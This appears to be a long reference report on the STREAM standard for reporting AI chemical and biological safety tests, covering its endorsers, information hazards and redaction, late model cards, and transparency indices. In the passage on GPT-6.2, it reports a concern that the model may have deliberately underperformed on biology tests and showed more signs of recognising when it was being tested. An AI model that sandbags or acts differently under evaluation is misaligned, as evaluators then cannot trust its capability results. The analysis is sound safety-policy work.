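The grades also leave out part of the evidence behind Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic ran a trial on whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and asked experts to probe it for dangerous behaviour. STREAM covers neither method, so Reed and colleagues did not grade them. After considering all its tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the level of help for which its policy requires those safeguards.

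### Tests from late 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and recommended grading newer ones. The rest of this section is this reference's own informal reading of a few later tests against STREAM's summary table, with no second grader, company review or scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. One of its biology tests, Bio-Probe, measures whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the company collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In each trial, it gave the model the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then asked for the probability that the experiment would support the hypothesis.

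This description covers several of STREAM's criteria at least in part. It gives the type of question, under 2(ii), and the source of the correct answers, under 2(iii). The academics had not made their results public, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, a problem developers are meant to check for under STREAM's expanded checklist. The number of questions, 2(i), is less clear, because OpenAI had 21 results but may have tested more than one hypothesis for each. The passage names the ability being tested but not an attacker or a weapon, which criterion 1(i) also covers. It includes no sample question, which all three companies left out in 2025. Turner quotes only selected passages, so OpenAI may give some of the missing details elsewhere in the card.

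Another test, from Sequitur Research, required GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on the results. According to the passage Turner quotes, the task would take several weeks in a real laboratory, the simulation assumed a well-equipped facility, and the model received no guidance once a run started. These facts help meet criterion 3(iii), on elicitation, which no company met in 2025. Full credit would also require details such as time or token limits and the settings that control randomness.

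OpenAI adds that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for a worrying result on this test. Under criterion 1(ii), a report should state what results, "if any", would rule a dangerous ability in or out, so a grader might give credit for the admission. The admission is useful because readers then know not to treat the score as a pass or a fail, but they still cannot tell what score would have changed OpenAI's assessment.

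The card is clearer about the overall conclusion, which criterion 6(i) covers. OpenAI decided that both models met its High threshold for biological and chemical abilities and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, according to the passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The card's contents list also separates the biology tests for the High threshold from those for the more serious Critical one, so readers can see which tests bear on each decision.

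Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. Neither finding proves that the model held back on the biology questions, but the possibility makes a low score less reassuring. A developer could answer all 28 questions in STREAM's summary table without discussing whether the model recognised the test or underperformed on purpose.

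Much of the detail on GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results comes from outside OpenAI. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, and states that this result comes from at least ten runs and excludes questions the model refused. Excluding refusals could distort the score if the model refused mainly the hardest questions. The effect seems likely to be small here, because SecureBio also tested a version without biological safeguards, and all four versions on its chart scored between about 59% and 62%.

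These details are relevant to the criteria for model version, safeguards, performance and alternative test conditions. They would not automatically improve a grade for OpenAI's card, because a STREAM grader looks only at the developer's own report. SecureBio's summary also gives the number of runs but no confidence interval beside the score. Under STREAM's rules, the number of runs alone would receive no credit for statistical uncertainty. SecureBio has published its full results and methods in a longer technical report.

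A change of format can also easily make the new score misleading. SecureBio's own score for o3 was 44%, which suggests a rise of about 17 points, assuming that SecureBio kept the same format and treated refusals in the same way. Comparing the new score with the 59% that OpenAI reported for o3 would suggest almost no progress in a year and a half.

Safeguards can differ between versions of one model, so readers need to know which version a developer tested. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all such requests under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The same issue arises with Anthropic's newest models. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are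 the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong biology safeguards because it is available to everyone. A low score for Fable could reflect those safeguards, so it would be weak evidence of what Mythos can do for the approved organisations that use it. Criteria 3(i) and 3(ii) together require a developer to make the difference clear.

SecureBio also published its timetable, which helps with criterion 6(iv), on how long a developer had to interpret its results before release. SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. The preliminary findings arrived early enough for OpenAI to change the model's refusals. The dates don't show how long OpenAI had to interpret its own test results.

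## Who backs STREAM, and what their backing shows

STREAM has no legal force, so it will change model reports only if developers choose to follow it, or if someone whose opinion they value asks them to. Its known supporters are mostly the people who wrote it and the specialists who commented on drafts. No government body, research organisation or consultancy appears to have endorsed it publicly, and no developer is known to have adopted it.

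### Five kinds of support

Staff of GovAI, SecureBio, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped write STREAM. Writing a standard is one of five ways to support it, which the table lists from least to most commitment.

| Kind of support | What the supporter puts in or puts at risk | Known cases for STREAM |
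|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Time spent commenting on a draft | 23 experts |
| Co-writing | The authors' own time and reputations | Staff of GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford HAI |
| Endorsing publicly | The organisation's name | None |
| Citing it in official guidance | A government body's advice to others | None |
| Using it in one's own reports | Extra disclosure at every release, which outsiders can grade | None |

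The order is approximate. A co-author who spends months writing a standard does more work for it than an organisation that signs a letter of support, but the co-author's work doesn't commit their employer, while the letter commits the whole organisation. Official citations vary even more, from suggestions for further reading to instructions for companies.

### The experts and the authors' employers

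McCaslin and colleagues describe STREAM as "developed in consultation with 23 experts". They chose people who knew about transparency standards, the design of chemical and biological tests, or research on misuse, but they do not claim that the 23 approved the final version. The total could therefore include people who opposed many of the criteria.

It is also unclear who the 23 were. The paper's acknowledgements name 28 people but not their employers, and at least one of the 28, Tom Reed, was an author of the standard. Readers therefore cannot tell which governments or companies took part.

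The consultation is some evidence of the standard's quality, because comments from AI companies, outside evaluators and biosecurity specialists make it less likely that STREAM demands something impractical or dangerous. The industry would also find it harder to complain that it wasn't consulted. But an employee's comments on a draft don't commit their company to anything.

The clearest statement from an author's employer is in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year. METR writes that "METR staff contributed to the STREAM standard", which it describes as covering "information that companies should share". This wording suggests approval, but METR does not call on any company to follow the standard. The report is also an appeal to donors, in which METR estimates that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026. The sentence about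 STREAM is best read as a record of what METR's staff had done.

SecureBio uses stronger language about AEF-1, a set of rules for outside evaluators. In its published principles for assessing models, it writes that it and other members of an evaluators' group "co-developed and have adopted" AEF-1. The omission of STREAM there is weak evidence of SecureBio's attitude toward it, because the principles govern SecureBio's own assessments and STREAM is mainly for developers. Still, an evaluator could adopt part of STREAM, since the template calls for an outside firm to describe the tests it knows best.

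GovAI's web page for STREAM lists no endorsers. It is risky to treat publication by GovAI as endorsement, because another of its reports, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, carries a notice that the work "represents the views of its authors, rather than the views of the organization". A STREAM author's position at Stanford HAI is even weaker evidence, because academics routinely publish without seeking their university's endorsement.

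Neither METR's report nor GovAI's page mentions an institutional endorsement, though one could exist elsewhere, such as on the standard's own website. The nearest equivalent is Delaney and colleagues' recommendation of STREAM, but it appears in a proposal that is also voluntary and needs supporters itself.

### Official guidance

Governments have started to advise evaluators on what to report, and they mostly refer to one another's documents. For example, Canada's AI safety institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?* on the website of ISED, the country's industry department. The post covers many of the same topics as STREAM, including the model version, the marking method and statistical uncertainty. For more detail, it refers readers to practices from NIST, guidance from an international network of government institutes, and a report template from a US government centre,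 but it does not mention STREAM.

This has plausible explanations other than disapproval. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, while the Canadian advice is for evaluators of every kind. Governments also have not decided how much they want to prescribe. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the network agreed that templates are an effective way to make tests transparent and repeatable. But participants at its 2025 meeting in San Diego could not agree on how flexible the templates should be. A body that endorsed STREAM's 28 criteria would be taking a side on that question.

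The network is willing to cite work from outside government. Its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), names METR's example protocol for evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. NAAIMES does not recommend following the protocol, but mentions it because many of the difficulties of testing agents are outside the document's scope and readers may want to look elsewhere. A similar reference to STREAM would bring it to the attention of more evaluators but put little pressure on developers. Guidance telling developers to report their biological tests according to STREAM's criteria would matter much more.

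Officials can also use a standard's ideas without naming it. The overlap between STREAM and the Canadian advice might reflect some influence, but both draw on ordinary scientific practice. A statistician would ask for confidence intervals without having read either. Counting only citations may therefore underestimate STREAM's effect, but treating every similarity as a sign of influence will exaggerate it.

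### Developers

No developer is known to have cited STREAM in a model report since August 2025, or to have said it follows the standard. A brief reference would be easy to miss in a 200-page card, and a safety team could work through the checklist privately. But full adoption by a leading developer would probably be visible, because a company that had filled in the whole template would have good reason to advertise it.

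OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind almost certainly know about the standard, since Reed and colleagues sent them their grades. But replying to Reed and colleagues doesn't amount to adopting the standard.

A report can meet some of STREAM's criteria even if its developer didn't use STREAM, as the three graded reports did before the standard existed. The fuller descriptions in some reports from late 2026 could have come from competition, advice from outside evaluators, or new legal requirements.

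Better evidence of STREAM's influence would be details that few developers would publish unless they were on a checklist, such as the performance forecast and the time the safety team had to consider the results. If several developers began to include both in the form STREAM recommends, the standard would be a likely cause even if none of them cited it. A completed STREAM template with an explanation for each omission would show conclusively that a developer had used the standard.

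### What endorsers could add, and what they may want

A government body could give STREAM public authority by endorsing it. Developers want good relations with the officials who may regulate them, and a request from a national institute is harder to ignore than one from a group of researchers. Some institutes could also provide the attestations that let a developer earn credit for details it withholds. The government would get reports that its own specialists could compare. It might also see endorsement as an easy way to appear active while it puts off legislation. Or it might avoid endorsing any standard so that it stays free to write its own.

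Research organisations bring technical knowledge. SecureBio designs and runs biological tests, so it can tell whether a reporting requirement would expose a misleading score. METR has wide experience of testing frontier models, although its main concern is loss of human control over AI rather than biological weapons. Both would benefit from using fuller reports in their own research, and both have ties to developers. METR states that companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it model access and tokens for its evaluations and research. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses which assessments companies paid for and does not accept funding that depends on the result.

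Consultancies could promote STREAM to their clients. Reed and colleagues credit Deloitte and the British AI company Faculty with tests that appear in Anthropic's report. Neither firm appears to have endorsed STREAM, and writing a test for a developer is not support for a reporting standard. But firms like these advise many organisations that buy AI systems. If they told clients to ask for a STREAM report before choosing a model, developers would get the request from paying customers as well as researchers.

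Consultancies that endorse STREAM would also have a commercial interest in it. A standard with more than a hundred detailed items creates paid work filling in the template, checking drafts and explaining results to boards, so a consultancy may gain from its endorsement even if model reports stay the same. This is no reason to reject its support, since accountants also earn money from accounting standards. A firm that writes tests has a second interest, because full disclosure could advertise a good test or reveal a poor one.

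Deloitte's test for Anthropic appeared without a sample question, and it is unclear which company chose to leave it out. If Deloitte endorsed STREAM and then agreed with Anthropic to publish one question with the dangerous parts blacked out, the endorsement would have changed what was reported. If Deloitte's next test after endorsing STREAM also appeared without a sample question, readers could reasonably discount its support.

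### How to judge an endorsement

No institution is known to have endorsed STREAM, so nobody can yet say how much such support is worth. A future endorsement would be informative if the endorser also changed how it behaves, since putting a sentence on a website takes almost no effort. An evaluator could write STREAM's requirements into its contracts and turn down work from developers that refused them. A government institute could publish the names of companies whose reports fell short, at some risk to its relations with them. The staff time that went into writing STREAM suggests that its authors thought the project worthwhile, but that time is already spent, and they lose nothing further if developers ignore the result.

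SecureBio already accepts a similar burden. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that the developer cannot present SecureBio's findings out of context. This takes effort for each model and may annoy a company whose cooperation SecureBio needs. Promising to check whether developers follow STREAM when they describe its tests would be a natural extension.

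An endorser that is both competent and independent is hard to find. SecureBio is well qualified to judge STREAM's biological criteria, but its staff helped to write them, so its endorsement would add little outside confirmation. METR has the same problem. A large consultancy or a general government department would be more independent, but might have to rely on outside experts. An institute with its own biosecurity specialists, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could be both competent and independent, though readers would want to know whether its staff had been among the 23 experts.

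An endorser's dependence on developers can make it more or less credible, depending on what it is claiming. An evaluator that relies on companies for access takes a risk when it asks them to disclose more than they would like, which makes the request more believable. But it has something to gain from praising a company for meeting the standard, so readers should look for a second opinion on that praise.

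An endorsement would also carry more weight if the endorser might withdraw it. None of the known statements about STREAM sets a condition. METR's could not, because it records a past event and will stay true however developers behave. A simple declaration of support would have much the same weakness, since the organisation's name could stay on a list for years while every company ignored the standard. An endorser could instead set a date by which it expected to see completed templates, pay independent graders to repeat the exercise by Reed and colleagues, and commit to publishing the results and reconsidering its support.

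An endorsement should also name the version of STREAM it supports. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the first version may contain errors or omissions that they will not endorse in future. If an endorsement does not name a version, readers cannot tell whether the organisation still supports a criterion that the authors later dropped, or ever considered one that they added.

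## Test details too dangerous to publish

Even a developer that wanted to meet all of STREAM's criteria would have good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a biological test may contain an information hazard, meaning a true detail that could help someone do harm. STREAM accepts that some material should stay private, as do benchmark designers and the companies. They disagree about how much to withhold and what to give readers instead.

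### The case against publishing everything

A good biological benchmark is a set of hard practical problems with answers that experts have checked, so it could serve as a partial manual for someone who wants to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of information hazards: how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to complete a critical step in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Test methods can be just as sensitive, because a developer that explained exactly how its testers got past a model's safeguards would show users how to do the same.

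A report can also do harm without any technical detail, by alerting people to a form of misuse they might not have considered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns of these "attention hazards" in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025. The Forum cites no case in which a published test helped an attacker. But waiting for a first case would be unwise, because nobody can withdraw a detail once it is public and a biological attack could kill a great many people.

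The law also limits publication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish the results, risk inadvertently breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A developer can describe these tests more fully, but they provide weaker evidence about whether AI can help with the dangerous tasks.

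The other main worry is that a model could train on published questions and then score well without having the skill they test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that the more test material is public, the harder it is to show that a model did not train on it. Some benchmark designers therefore release only a small sample. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which presents a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, includes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations.

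These are strong arguments for withholding test questions, answers and methods of defeating safeguards. They don't justify withholding the number of questions, the graders' qualifications or the margin of error, which would not help an attacker or a model in training. Most of STREAM's reporting criteria call for similarly harmless details.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum's brief sorts information from biological tests into three tiers. It covers human trials and red-teaming as well as benchmarks, so its scope is wider than STREAM's.

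| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there | Reason for the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, outline of methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, safe sample tasks, main findings, limitations | Outsiders can judge the result and build on it, at little risk |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, go-betweens | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and interpretation, techniques for enhancing the model | Specialists need it to improve their tests, but it could guide attackers or draw their attention |
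| 3. Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or government agencies | Exploitable weaknesses of a specific model, details of training data, private datasets | The risks outweigh the benefits even within a trusted network |

The scheme is deliberately cautious and lets information move to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard. Some information can move later. For example, a developer might disclose a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

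Eight of the 18 items can change tier depending on the test's results. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, but perhaps not if one of them has a dangerous weakness. The brief is inconsistent about what to do when such a model is already public. It recommends naming the model in one passage, so that outside security experts can help, but recommends against publication in another.

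Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the tests have found little to exploit. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is a sensible precaution, but the public would then learn least about the most dangerous models. The exception could also come to apply to most frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models are already above its High threshold, although the company still published test results for them.

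The tiers conflict with STREAM most clearly over the detailed account of elicitation it calls for. The Forum puts this detail in Tier 2, though it notes that many experts wanted it public and that there was no consensus. It suggests publishing the hours spent enhancing the model, or general principles such as the use of tools. A report written that way might have left out the token budget that allowed an outside critic to question Anthropic's RNA test. The Forum would also keep the detailed methods of human trials out of public reports, although those trials can be a developer's most important evidence.

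The Frontier Model Forum is made up of the developers themselves, and its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum consulted specialists on the tiers, but says the tiers reflect preliminary thinking across its member firms. The companies whose tests outsiders want to check have therefore proposed what outsiders may see.

The Forum also cites proprietary concerns, in addition to safety, as a reason to keep training data private and limit access to custom benchmarks. Its trusted networks include other developers, and it suggests that they could share private test sets through the Forum itself. A rival's safety team may have a good use for such a test, but if a company can show a detail to its competitors and not to an independent critic, readers may reasonably ask whether danger is the real reason for withholding it.

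### Redaction and attestation under STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues share this worry but propose a different remedy. The developer would leave the sensitive detail out of the model report, show it to an independent body such as a national AI institute, and print that body's attestation in the report.

Suppose a developer has a private test on modifying pathogens, and its staff have found ways around the model's safeguards so they can measure the model's full ability. The developer does not want to publish the questions or the bypass methods.

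A developer can publish a sample question with the dangerous details redacted. The STREAM paper includes an invented example, numbered BAM-23, that asks for a laboratory protocol to enhance a trait of a pathogen. The redactions remove the trait, the pathogen and the procedure in the sample answer. Readers can still see the four parts that an answer must cover, the type of laboratory it should assume, and the approximate lengths of the missing passages (600 and 450 words). The developer in the example adds that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. These details show readers that the test demands long, detailed plans, which is the kind of information missing from Anthropic's account of the Deloitte test. STREAM does not require an outside signature for a redacted question.

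Methods for bypassing a model's safeguards need outside review. In its public report, the developer describes the general types of method its staff tried and how much effort they spent (240 hours over six weeks in one of the paper's samples). It sends the actual prompts and test logs to an institute, whose specialists check that the public summary matches the logs, and perhaps whether a determined attacker could have done better. The developer publishes their statement beside the test results. A grader would then give the report credit for the missing prompts, as Reed and colleagues were prepared to do in 2025 if a report cited sensitivity as the reason for an omission.

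The wording of the statement matters a great deal. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text for every criterion, but none of it provides a model for this statement. Their closest example is an invented risk assessment that mentions 12 threat scenarios too sensitive to describe. In it, the developer writes that six US government experts reviewed its methods and confirmed its risk rating. Readers of a real report should want to see the experts' own words, because a developer's summary could leave out any reservations the experts had.

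### What readers can infer from an attestation

STREAM requires an attestation "relevant to this information", which could mean several things. An institute could confirm that it received a file, that the public summary of the file is accurate, or that the tests were rigorous. Only the last would help readers much in judging the quality of the evidence, and none would mean that the model is safe.

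No model report from 2025 or 2026 appears to include an attestation about withheld details of a chemical or biological test. The closest examples concern sabotage (the risk that a model's own harmful actions contribute to a catastrophe) and appear in separate reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted texts. METR judged the redactions on their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether anything hidden was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report.

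METR found the redactions justified on balance. It also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted material about differences between models, and the final version described the kind of evidence METR had seen. METR relied on that evidence when it agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Claude Opus 4.1. The public cannot check this step, but it knows which claim depends on redacted evidence and who has examined that evidence, which is much more informative than a signature alone.

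METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, examined five redacted passages. Anthropic had cited intellectual property as the reason for four of the redactions and public safety for only one. METR accepted that publishing any of the passages in full would disadvantage Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding. But it found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself. METR also agreed with the report's overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. A reader who saw only that METR had approved the redactions would have missed this criticism.

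The 2026 review also exposes a gap that attestations share. Redaction marks show readers where a company has removed something from its draft, but not what the company left out from the start. Anthropic privately told METR some relevant facts that were missing even from the full report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included them. One was that an automated check for bad incentives in Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. METR published this fact itself and added that a basic human review had largely settled its concern.

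### Who checks the need for secrecy, and who will sign

Under STREAM, the developer decides what is too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues flag some likely cases and leave the rest to developers' "best judgment". The outside body does not have to agree that an omission was necessary. Because STREAM also lets developers keep proprietary methods private, a company could get the same credit for withholding a trade secret as for withholding dangerous details. A simple improvement would be to require the signatory to state whether it accepts the reason for each omission, as METR did.

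Anthropic has adopted part of this approach for its risk reports, which are separate from its model cards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company acknowledges each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, such as legal duties, intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Its outside reviewers are supposed to comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. But the policy requires a full outside review only if the redactions are significant and the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Heavy redactions about biological weapons would not trigger a full review if no model in the report had crossed that threshold.

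Reviews outside those conditions are optional. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, could have requested one for the company's August 2026 risk report but did not. He thought it should at least request one next time.

STREAM has no fallback if nobody suitable will sign, so the developer gets no credit for the missing detail even if it looked for a signatory. An institute might refuse for reasons unrelated to the quality of the test, such as having too few specialists, having only a few days before the release, or not wanting the public to think it has approved the model. Laws that prevent publication could also prevent a developer from showing the material to an institute in another country. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for public outside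 review of its risk reports.

If few bodies are willing to sign, developers could turn to whichever is most willing. McCaslin and colleagues require an independent body but do not define independence, so an evaluator that depends on the developer for income or access might qualify. Developers could make such a choice easier to spot by naming every body they asked and giving the reasons for any refusals.

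Developers could also let more than one outsider see the material. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, plans to keep its most dangerous prompts and answers out of public repositories but may share them for audits, replication or defensive research. Applicants should state their purpose, affiliation and plans for handling the data, and may receive only the part they need. If a developer shared its private tests this way, several critics could examine its claims instead of one, but it would have to vet the applicants, and every additional copy would make a leak more likely.

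## Late and missing reports, and outside scores of disclosure

In 2025, several leading companies released models weeks before publishing their safety reports, or without any report. Outside groups now grade companies on how much they disclose, though a low grade can have several causes besides secrecy.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and said the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The AI policy newsletter Transformer complained in *Google breaks its promises* that the announcement never mentioned safety.

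On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published a week later. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told another news site that the release was "experimental" and that Google wanted to collect feedback from a limited group before the full launch, when it would publish the card. But Google had already opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

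Google published the first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It has a cover and seven numbered pages. It gives five automated safety results, all as changes from an older Gemini model, so readers could see that the new model broke Google's content rules less often but not how often it broke them. Google wrote that it had also tested for severe risks under its Frontier Safety Framework, but it gave no results and promised a separate report soon.

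Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was holding back results until the full launch. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

On 28 April Google issued a 17-page version with results on dangerous capabilities. The 9 May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March model had reached the company's early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the level Google considers dangerous, and that Google was preparing more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The delay mattered because the public had used the model for at least 34 days before it could read any of this.

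The revised card does not answer Bankston's question, because it gives no test dates. Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. That reasoning would have allowed Google to release 2.5 before finishing these tests on it. A longer technical report followed in late June.

### What companies had promised in Seoul

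Google had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to share more detailed information with their home governments and to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments and academics took part in assessing risks.

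On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, of breaking these commitments. News reports counted 60 British parliamentarians among the signatories, and the letter's web page, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now lists 63. The signatories asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

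The complaint about lateness is hard to prove from the wording, because none of the passages quoted in the letter or the press sets a deadline. Google did publish, and it could argue that an experimental release was not yet a deployment. That argument is weak for a model that anyone could use, since people need to know about its risks when they start using it, but the wording the signatories agreed to leaves room for it.

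The complaint about outside testers is stronger. In April Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The fuller card mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google did not name any until August, when it told TIME that it had shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute, and that the institute had received it only after the release. Five months of silence is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain how governments are involved "if at all", because Google could have answered even if no government had been involved.

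### Other gaps, and the position in late 2026

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025. It published the tool's safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring. Its stated reasons were that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and that OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks.

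OpenAI's reason is partly persuasive, since a weaker model adds less risk once the company has tested a stronger one. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety results. Readers therefore could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had not. If each company decides which of its models are at the frontier, it also decides which releases need a report.

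By the second half of 2026 the largest developers were publishing cards regularly. OpenAI published its card for the GPT-6.2 models on the day it released them. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists cards for many Gemini versions, with updates on 21 July and 13 August 2026. The page gives the date of each card's last update but not the model's release date, so the list alone cannot show whether the cards were on time. Cards also vary greatly in length; Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 is more than thirty times as long as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

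### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on disclosure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, which has 100 indicators of whether a company discloses particular information. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

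The team contacted 23 companies in 2025 and scored 13. Seven wrote their own transparency reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered public information with help from AI agents, whose findings it checked by hand. It then gave companies a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

The index's average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

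A company can score high on the index while reporting poorly on dangerous capabilities, because only five of the 100 indicators are in the group on risks. A developer could describe its biological tests perfectly and gain just a few points. Anthropic, despite its very long model cards, was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. In support of one complaint from the previous sections, Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish test results without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests.

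### How much of the 17-point fall was real

Part of the fall between 2024 and 2025 came from a change in which companies were scored. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists four companies scored for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers lowered the 2025 average by about 8.5 points, half of the total fall. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 also dropped out, which further weakens the comparison.

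The team also changed the questions for the first time since the index began. It added topics, including a group of seven indicators on monitoring after release, and made several existing questions more demanding. For example, companies previously had to describe several risks, but the 2025 edition requires an organised list of the risks they considered during development. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

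The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Companies had earned points in 2024 by using their reports to publish new information. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports that year but left the first draft to the researchers in 2025. A company that stops writing its own report can therefore lose points without removing anything from its website, although its refusal is itself a small loss of transparency.

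Some of the decline still looks real. Of the nine companies the team scored in both years, seven had lower scores and two had higher ones. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. All nine faced the same new questions, so harder questions alone probably do not explain the largest losses. The changes may, however, have suited some companies better than others.

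The clearest evidence that some companies became more secretive comes from those that answered a question one year and not the next. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024. In 2025 it disclosed none of them, although it still had one of the three highest scores. But we cannot conclude from the averages that the industry as a whole became 17 points more secretive.

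### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies on their safety practices in general. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

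The table gives the overall grade and the two areas closest to model reports.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The information-sharing grade covers much more than model reports. Its ten indicators include a company's stance on AI regulation, whether it endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could improve its model cards and still get a poor grade because of its lobbying. The risk-assessment grade is more relevant because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, human trials and outside testing. But it reflects the quality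 of the testing as well as the reporting, so a low grade could mean that the company ran few tests or that it did not report the tests it ran.

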